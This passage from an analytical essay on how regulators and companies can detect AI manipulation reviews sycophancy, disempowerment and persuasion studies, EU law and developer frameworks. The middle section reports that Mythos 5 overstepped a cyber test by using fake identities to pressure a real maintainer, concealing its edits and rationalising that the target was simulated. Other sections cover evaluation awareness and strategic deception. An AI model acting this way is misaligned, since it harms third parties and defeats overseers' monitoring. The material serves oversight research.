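An inspector checking incentives could have flagged the problem before OpenAI trained the model by testing, as Shapira and colleagues did, whether the reward favoured agreeing with mistaken users. The test would have had to cover the combined reward, because the separate parts had looked harmless. An inspector looking for intent to manipulate would probably have found none, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was planning to change anyone's mind.

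OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because its flattery was so crude that users complained. A model that flattered more skilfully would have done at least as well in the user comparison and attracted fewer complaints, so it might have stayed in use for months. OpenAI has since promised to block a release if testers have serious concerns, even when the metrics are good. That policy would have stopped this update, but testers may not notice more skilful flattery.

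### Conversations that users rated highly

Approval can also be misleading when nobody has just changed the model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of *disempowerment*. Under the paper's definition, people are disempowered when they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these results.

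One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied patterns using machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
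| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

At the first rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. The risk was also concentrated in a few subjects. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and fewer than 1% of those about software.

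Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the severe cases in the first row amount to only about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly given that rating to one harmless conversation in every 5,000, about 300 of them would be mistakes. Other errors would make the rates too low. The filter discarded just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regretted taking Claude's advice may never have returned to say so. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it could not detect influence that built up over months.

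When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by validating what they already believed, and next most often by being falsely precise about things nobody could know. It seldom invented facts. For example, some users took technical glitches or events at work as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. Others asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". In the most common pattern, users sought the distortion and built on it themselves, and Claude followed their lead rather than a plan of its own.

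Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that people prefer replies that mislead them. They may simply rate a heartfelt conversation about a relationship more warmly than help with a spreadsheet, whatever Claude says. But the researchers also used invented prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave higher scores to the more disempowering ones. A difference in subject is less likely to explain that result. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings would reflect what they want.

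For the effect target, satisfaction is therefore a poor stand-in for benefit, particularly right after a conversation. The problem gets worse if a company uses ratings both to train a system and to evaluate it, because training then raises the score whether or not users benefit more. OpenAI did this with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, using thumbs-up data to help train the model and as one of the measures for judging it. Negative ratings are more informative because, as OpenAI observes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Inspectors can therefore investigate complaints without treating praise as proof of safety.

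The feedback data also show why it is hard to find a baseline. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but users' trust in AI and the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause without random assignment to different models.

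### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Inspectors might instead monitor what assistants say in everyday conversations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tested how often assistants use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They used 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge to start 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, and told the model to be persuasive in only some of them.

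Without that instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. A test that flags nearly every model reply can't help an inspector find the dangerous ones. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones, but giving someone reasons is usually the opposite of manipulation. Humans relied more on negative emotions and personal stories, and only humans made threats.

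These figures don't show that the models were more persuasive than the people. The simulated users had no real beliefs to change, and longer replies have more room for techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under test, did most of the labelling. Two human experts who labelled a sample of the AI replies agreed well overall but only moderately on the average technique, which suggests that some of the rarer techniques are hard to recognise.

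The results on mental health show why a count of techniques needs context. The models used encouragement in 53.1% of their replies on that subject, compared with 19.6% across all subjects. Encouragement may help a depressed student ask for support, but it can also strengthen a frightened person's belief in a conspiracy, as in some conversations Sharma and colleagues studied.

### The maintainer and the fake accounts

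Sycophantic systems influence people by pleasing them, but in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure someone who wasn't its user. AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

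In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

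The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

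An inspector who looked only at effects would have recorded one failed attempt at persuasion. A more persuasive system might have succeeded with the same plan, so waiting for an effect may mean learning of the danger only after the damage. Outsiders could not check the incentives either, because AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies. Monitoring for technical anomalies would be less useful against a system that persuades people through ordinary conversation, because that might produce no unusual traffic.

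### What the model was trying to do

The inquiries that followed provide some of the best evidence so far on the intent of a system that tried to manipulate a real person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. A technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives the detailed results.

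The researchers replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. Another system simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the situation.

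With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 replays. Yet with only about four additions, on average, it already said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 replays. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would hurt someone. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

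Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its arguments for this were poor. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it was targeting must be part of it, which assumes that attacking this person was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions allow them to finish the task, but they could not test this.

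This makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An AI pension adviser could similarly conclude, wrongly, that every hesitant saver secretly wants to switch funds. An inspector who read its reasoning would then find concern for savers and no plan to exploit them.

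There is strong evidence that Mythos 5 intended to influence the maintainer by deception. It created the fake identities to win approval for its code, and tried to hide what it had done when someone challenged it. It is much less certain whether it intended to harm someone it regarded as real. In August, AISI could not say when the model understood that its actions had real consequences. In the replays, the model could recognise the likely harm when asked, but what it says it believes when asked may not be the belief that guides it during a long task.

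The causal definitions of intent judge an agent by its own model of the world, so a convenient false belief could excuse it. A safeguard could avoid this problem by prohibiting the system from trying to win a person's approval through false identities, whether or not it thinks the person is real, unless the operator has explicitly authorised this. Inspectors would then have to establish only what the system was trying to achieve and how. Operators could still authorise role-play and security exercises.

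Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.3% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and none for its Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting. The low rates for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models much more often considered that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

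### The missing effect on elections and markets

Researchers have not yet clearly traced any effect on elections or markets to conversations with AI, although such effects might be visible by now if AI is as persuasive as laboratory experiments suggest. Linch's ranking reflects this gap by placing current systems lower outside the laboratory than in it.

One possible explanation is that people give little attention to political or commercial persuasion unless they are paid to. Sharma and colleagues found that about 40% of conversations with Claude concerned software development, where they saw little risk of disempowerment. The effects of a single conversation also mostly fade within months, and a change of opinion does not reliably lead to action. Persuasion that has large effects in the laboratory could therefore have only small effects on how people vote.

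Slow adoption by the public is a weaker explanation for the missing effects, since ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users in early 2025. Slow adoption by campaigns, charities and sales teams is more plausible. The experiment in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers dates only from 2026, and organisations need time to change how they work. If their slow adoption is the main reason, the effects could appear quickly once they make those changes.

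Competing messages may also cancel out. If two parties use equally persuasive systems, many voters could switch sides without changing the result much. An inspector who measured only the average would find no effect, even though AI had influenced many individual decisions. Inspectors can partly solve this by tracking how many people change their minds in each direction, if they have a comparison group to show how many would have done so anyway.

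Finally, the effects may be real but too small and widespread to detect. Suppose researchers compare support for a party among people who use AI and similar people who don't, and support is close to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, they need about

n = 3.92 / d²

people in each group. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people required.

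| Difference in support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | about 157,000 |

In an election with 30 million voters, half a percentage point of support is 150,000 votes, which could decide a close race. A survey of 10,000 people would probably miss a shift that small. A larger survey would solve only part of the problem, because other differences between people who use AI and people who avoid it could easily affect support by more than half a point.

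Influence in markets is also hard for outsiders to detect, though less so for the companies involved. A shopping platform that runs randomised tests on millions of customers could detect an influence that regulators can't.

Current evidence can't settle which explanation is right. Inattention and fading effects are probably the main reasons no large shift has appeared, but they don't rule out a shift of half a point. Diffuse effects matter most for the effect target because inspectors could wrongly find no effect and approve a system that is already changing election outcomes. If the explanation is instead that people are paying little attention or organisations are slow to adopt AI, a finding of no effect is roughly correct for now, and inspectors can repeat the measurement when conditions change.

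Inspectors can look for some diffuse influence without measuring its effect on voters. For example, they could ask an assistant thousands of matched questions about rival parties and check whether it consistently presents one more favourably. Poungpeth and colleagues found that 34.3% of the models' replies used framing (emphasising some aspects of a subject over others), so inspectors would have plenty to compare. They could find a consistent slant before an election and without a comparison group of voters untouched by AI, though it would not prove that anyone had changed their vote.

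## Combining the targets in law, company frameworks and defences

Each target can catch cases that another misses, so regulators may want to test for all three. OpenAI's trial with users missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update, but inspecting the reward could have revealed it. Mythos 5's fake accounts failed to persuade the maintainer but were strong evidence of intent. Regulators who test for all three targets also need a rule for what to do when the tests give conflicting results.

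### Acting on one failed test or on three

Suppose a regulator tests pension advisers from many companies for their incentives, intent and effects. It could block an adviser if any test finds a problem, or only if all three do. Suppose also that each test misses 20% of manipulative advisers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and that these errors are independent.

Under the "any" rule, a manipulative adviser escapes only if all three tests miss it, which happens in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. But an honest adviser has to pass all three, so the regulator wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of honest advisers. The "all" rule almost never blocks an honest adviser, but it releases a manipulative one if even one test misses it, which happens in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of cases. Requiring two failed tests out of three is a compromise, with both error rates between those of the other two rules.

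| Rule for blocking an adviser | Manipulative advisers missed | Honest advisers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any test finds a problem | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two tests do | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three tests do | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The best rule depends on the consequence of failing a test. A false alarm rate of 14% may be tolerable if a failed test only leads to a closer look, but it would be far too high if a failed test led to a fine. A regulator could investigate after one failed test and take the adviser off the market after two.

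The three tests don't detect quite the same thing, although these figures assume they do. A sycophantic adviser with no plan to influence anyone passes even a perfect intent test, so the "all" rule would release it even if no inspector made a mistake. That rule in effect limits manipulation to influence that training rewarded, the system intended and the saver felt. The "any" rule is too broad, because a test for any incentive to influence people would flag nearly every product.

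### When the tests fail together

The 0.8% figure also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that in one manipulative case in ten, something blinds all three tests at once, and that in the other nine they fail independently as before. Under the "any" rule, the regulator now misses

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

of manipulative advisers, more than thirteen times as many. A fourth test of the same quality would lower this only to 10.1%, because the shared cause would blind that test too. Halving the number of cases with a shared cause would lower it to 5.8%.

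Evaluation awareness could be such a cause. An adviser that recognises tests may behave well both in a trial with volunteers and in a staged test of its intent. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could lead developers to miss dangerous capabilities before release. Inspecting the reward is better protected, since good behaviour during a test doesn't change what training rewarded.

Another possible cause is that the system persuades the inspectors. If they ask it to explain its training records, summarise its conversations and describe its own aims, it shapes their view of all three kinds of evidence. It wouldn't have to lie, because inspectors who trust it may read ambiguous results charitably. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving each test to a different team, keeping some inspectors from ever talking with the system, and setting the pass standard before anyone sees the results.

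The tests can also fail together if one company supplies all the evidence. The company chooses which version of the adviser to hand over, which training records to show and which customers to study, and even honest choices can cause mistakes. For instance, the outside testers whose work appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) examined an earlier version of the model. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, so the value of the outside tests depended partly on Google's own judgement.

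One partial remedy is to let independent assessors work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within. The arrangement includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Embedded assessors can learn much more than someone who sees only the finished model, but they still depend on OpenAI for access.

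Developers can also keep a test independent by not using it in training. If a company rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, that reasoning becomes poor evidence of the model's intent. Google reports that it penalised Gemini 3 Pro for long reasoning but, with minor exceptions, computed the other rewards without using the reasoning text.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act combines several tests in one rule. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The ban has applied since 2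 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on how to interpret it two days later, but Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they are not binding.

The phrase "the objective, or the effect" is an "any" rule, so a regulator can rely on either intent or effects. But it is only one part of the ban, and the guidelines require every part to be met, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of failing to prove each of the technique, the objective, the effect and the likely harm in a genuine case, and that these failures are independent. It would fail to prove both objective and effect in only 4% of genuine cases. Because it must also prove the technique and the harm, it would miss 1 − 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 39%, of genuine cases.

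A superhuman persuader would make most of these conditions harder to prove. The regulator has to identify a forbidden technique, but an honest human adviser might have written any of the adviser's messages. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the ban on subliminal techniques also covers people who know about a technique but cannot resist it, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the technique went unnoticed.

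The word "purposefully" raises the question of how a machine can have a purpose. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a test for a draft of the law with three conditions: training rewards the system for an outcome, the system aims at that outcome through a particular action, and people are largely unaware of its method. This gives regulators something to measure, but it is another "all" rule. A pension adviser that got its goal from one line in a prompt might escape because training never rewarded that goal. Franklin and colleagues also note that guilt trips can manipulate people who know what is happening, so requiring covertness would exclude some genuine cases.

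To prove an effect, the regulator needs to know what the person would have decided without the influence. The draft that Franklin and colleagues examined covered influence that impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and the final Act contains nearly the same words. After a saver has used the adviser for five years, nobody may know what they would otherwise have decided. Franklin and colleagues also argued that the law should protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want long before they act on it. If the regulator waits until the saver acts, the saver may by then sincerely want the riskier fund.

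Incentives fall largely outside the ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover research, development or laboratory testing before a product goes on the market. A company could therefore train an adviser on sales fees without breaking Article 5 at that stage. Once the adviser is on sale, its training records could still be useful evidence of its objective, but savers would already be using it.

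The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that left the existing ban on manipulation in force. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that it added two separate prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also gave the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, a larger role in enforcement and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A stronger AI Office might be able to afford the specialists that tests of incentives and intent require.

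The EU also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to society, including harmful manipulation. Developers can therefore examine this risk before a product harms anyone, but they also write much of their own test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its measures under the code, shows that such a test may contain little.

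### What Google and OpenAI measure

Besides following the law, many developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google still describes it as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, so that severe additional harm is reasonably likely. This capability threshold concerns what someone could do with the model, so Google does not have to establish what the model intends or what its training rewarded. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google requires a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and an internal body decides whether to accept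 the argument.

Google applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in a study with 610 people. Some talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model did. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold.

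In the same assessment, however, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, with or without instructions to persuade. Outside testers also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google treated the deception as a different risk and judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was poor at avoiding detection. Under an "any" rule, either result could have led to a closer look at manipulation. Google instead relied mainly on the study with people, which makes sense for a capability threshold but leaves the other evidence with little influence on the decision.

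The threshold may also fail to keep up with improvements in persuasion. Google relies partly on general benchmarks to decide whether to reassess a new version of a model. In the *Science* experiments, later training made a large difference to persuasion, so a new version could become much more persuasive without a notable change in its benchmark results. Running a small persuasion trial after every major round of training would reduce that risk.

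Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it expects that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. For a superhuman persuader, Google would have to show that those defences still protected people who had used the model for months, and took effect faster than its influence spread.

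OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most severe risks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the critic thezvi, quotes the first version's highest threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revised framework.

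In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion badly because its harms usually build up gradually. Slow influence is also the hardest kind to measure, and its victims may never complain, although gradual harm arguably gives a company time to notice and respond. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

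Under the published *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but did not mention persuasion. OpenAI does cover manipulation in its governance framework, where it calls its approach exploratory. That document sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release.

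That argument is strongest for organised influence campaigns, which a company may recognise from patterns across many accounts. It is weaker for a model that manipulates its own users in private conversations, where there may be no suspicious accounts. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control also describe future models whose evasion cannot be reliably detected by monitoring. If such a model were also a superhuman persuader, monitoring alone would not be enough. OpenAI would have to prove that its monitors can detect manipulation by models trying to evade them, and that it can intervene before people make irreversible decisions.

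### Helping the person in the conversation

Safeguards can also help the person decide well, whatever the adviser does. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a *warden*, a second language model that reads a conversation and privately warns the user about possible manipulation. The warden cannot see the first model's reasoning or block its messages.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: hiring a candidate, giving a coding assistant access to files, choosing a business strategy and investing in one of three funds. For two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. In the investment task, for instance, it pushed a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee. The manipulative AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments,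 39 for file access and 38 for business strategy. The reduction for hiring was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest recommendation to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation, and reinforced the fears of users already worried about the worst case. A similar warden could talk a saver out of a sensible move to the riskier pension fund.

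Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of conversations in which the AI is manipulative. If every bad decision costs the same, the warden helps on balance when

35.0p > 8.6(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 20%. If giving in to manipulation costs ten times as much as rejecting good advice, the figure falls to about 2.4%. People would therefore benefit most from a warden for large decisions, or with products that already have a poor record. This calculation treats the 8.6 points as pure loss, which is somewhat pessimistic. In the file task, users who refused the honest assistant's full request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the files it needed.

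An interface can also expose an adviser's tactics within the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that tags suspicious messages, highlights the wording, explains how it might influence the reader and names the hidden incentive behind it. In an experiment, 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice, and those who saw the explanations moved 78% less towards that objective. They also rated the model less reliable and its advice more biased.

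All of these people talked with a manipulative model, so the result doesn't show whether the interface would also make people reject honest advice. Disclosure in general calls for caution because earlier research found that some people give biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, feel pressed to follow advice they distrust, or recognise manipulation without changing what they do. Design also matters, since 12 people interviewed about an early version of the interface mostly ignored a panel that listed every tactic used so far, but used short labels attached to the messages. The labels added little when the manipulation was already obvious.

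Inspectors could make such an interface more accurate. A tool that sees only the conversation can only infer why an adviser recommends a fund. If inspectors have already found that sales fees raised the adviser's reward during training, the tool can show the saver that finding. This would be useful even when nobody can prove that the adviser intends anything.

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which can be a person or a weaker AI. Wachowiak and colleagues list debate among existing proposals for overseeing models more capable than their overseers. For example, one adviser could argue for the riskier fund while another pointed out the fund's worst year, which the first had left out. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and the conspiracy experiments give mixed evidence on this. When an AI wasn't required to be truthful, it raised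 belief about as much as it lowered it, but a second conversation that rebutted the false claims more than reversed the effect. Those were separate one-sided conversations, so they don't show which side would win a direct debate.

Independent fact-checking would probably make debate more reliable, because the instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the AI that promoted conspiracies far more than the one that opposed them. It would help less with questions of value, such as how much risk a saver should accept. Even excellent debaters could not find a correct answer to that question, though they could explain how much each fund might lose.

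### How strong the helper must be, and who checks it

The warden experiment suggests that a helper can be weaker than the system it watches. The manipulative AI was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older, less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. In these simulations, wardens reduced manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3% of cases, and even wardens much weaker than the manipulator cut it by 21.2 percentage points on average.

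A weak helper can succeed because its task is easier. It may only need to point out a missing fact or suggest waiting, while the manipulator has to lead someone to a particular choice. For example, if a calculator shows someone the total fees on two funds, even a superhuman persuader would have difficulty explaining the difference away.

However, the gap between two versions of Gemini may be much smaller than the gap between a current warden and a superhuman persuader. Such a persuader could avoid every tactic the warden recognises, or spread its influence over months of messages that look harmless one at a time. It could also undermine the warden in advance by telling the saver that safety tools always overreact. The saver would then have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar warning over a familiar adviser. To find out how much more capable a manipulator can be before a warden stops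 working, researchers could train the manipulator to get past a particular warden, repeat the experiment over many sessions, and gradually widen the difference in ability.

The warden also influences people, so someone has to check it. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it sometimes pushed them away from good investments. A pension company that supplied both the adviser and the warden could design the warden to say nothing about the company's own funds and readily criticise a rival's. Two systems built on the same model might also share blind spots. Savers would be better protected if they could choose a warden from another supplier. This need not require special technology, since Wachowiak and colleagues used an ordinary public model.

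Inspectors can test a warden more easily than a general assistant if its job is narrow. They can give it conversations with known correct answers, count the warnings it misses and the honest advice it wrongly flags, and check whether its errors favour one company. Its developer should not earn more when it raises more alarms, or users will receive needless warnings. Some trust is still necessary after these checks, but it is trust in a smaller system with fewer reasons to influence anyone.

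### Testing in stages

The three targets need different evidence, which becomes available at different times. A company could inspect incentives before it trains the adviser, test intent before release and measure effects after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division by stage for a wider range of risks. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after public release.

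For the pension adviser, the findings from each stage would show what to look for in the next. The first inspection might find that gullible customers could give high ratings to flattering advice. The company could change the reward at this stage at little cost. If it kept the ratings, the intent test could focus on whether the adviser treats gullible savers differently. After release, the company could give a random group of customers access first and compare their choices and knowledge of fees with those of customers still waiting.

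Testing in stages can also obscure whether a company is applying the "any" rule or the "all" rule. If the adviser must pass every stage, a failure at any of them stops it. But a company might save money by testing intent only when the reward looks suspicious, and measuring effects only when the intent test also finds something. It would then act only on an adviser that failed all three stages, and in the invented example it would miss 49% of manipulative ones. Companies should therefore measure effects even when the earlier stages find nothing.

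Cost is the most obvious objection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its advanced models in research takes roughly 20% of the computing power those models use to produce output. It limits this by running simple detectors on everything and sending only suspicious activity to automated investigators that need more computing power. A warden requires running a second model on every turn, and trials with people cost money and delay releases. Small companies might not be able to afford all of this. Regulators could require the full set of tests only for advisers that many people use or that handle large decisions, and let companies share test results for a common base model. But a company that changes the instructions or the training would still have to test its own version.

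Responsibility can also become unclear. The model's developer might say that the pension company wrote the sales instructions, the pension company might say that the model had passed its safety tests, and the warden's supplier might say that the saver ignored a warning. A regulator can prevent this by making one company responsible for the finished adviser, including what its suppliers contributed. That company would then have a reason to demand training records from the developer before buying the model.

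Several layers of testing can also create false assurance. Testers may work less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If this raised each test's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the "any" rule would miss 6.4% of manipulative advisers instead of 0.8%, even with independent errors. That is still better than one careful test, which would miss 20%. But false assurance becomes dangerous if people hear that an adviser has passed three inspections and then trust it with decisions that nobody inspected. Regulators could limit this risk by occasionally submitting advisers secretly trained to manipulate and publishing how many pass every test.

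### Limiting persuasion without judging it

Regulators could instead limit how persuasive a system may be, or how much contact it has with people, without having to decide whether its influence was manipulative. Developers could choose not to reward models for changing minds during training. They could also limit how much a model writes and how fast, since holding AI to human length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters.

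Other risks already have rules of this kind. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of a model called Astra after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities, without having to establish what the model intended. A persuasion limit could work the same way. If an adviser moved people further than the limit in a randomised trial, the company would have to weaken the adviser, restrict it or add safeguards. Inspectors would still need a comparison group, but they would not need to know which choice was right for each saver or what the saver would choose after long reflection.

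A limit on persuasion also restricts honest help, such as persuading patients to take an effective drug. The limit could exempt questions with well-established answers, but someone would have to decide which questions qualify. Limits also work poorly if only some developers adopt them, because customers who want a more persuasive sales tool can buy one elsewhere. Google similarly says that some of its own safeguards would do much less good unless the whole industry used them.

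Limits on exposure are easier to check because inspectors can count users, hours and messages. Suppose an adviser reaches a million savers and changes the decisions of 10% of them, or 100,000 people. If a new version changes the decisions of 20%, halving the number of savers it reaches would keep the total at 100,000. But each remaining saver would face a stronger persuader, so the limit protects society as a whole better than it protects individuals. Regulators could also restrict the subjects an AI may discuss persuasively, as OpenAI does with political campaigning and lobbying. It is usually easier to tell whether a message supports a candidate than whether it manipulates voters, but a slanted answer to an ordinary question about tax policy could escape the restriction.

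For single large decisions, a cooling-off period might be enough. The pension company could make savers wait before a switch takes effect, and keep the adviser from raising the subject during the wait. Savers would have time to consult someone else, and the delay would do little harm if the advice was good. The length of the wait would matter, because about two-fifths of the conversations' effect in the *Science* experiments remained after a month.
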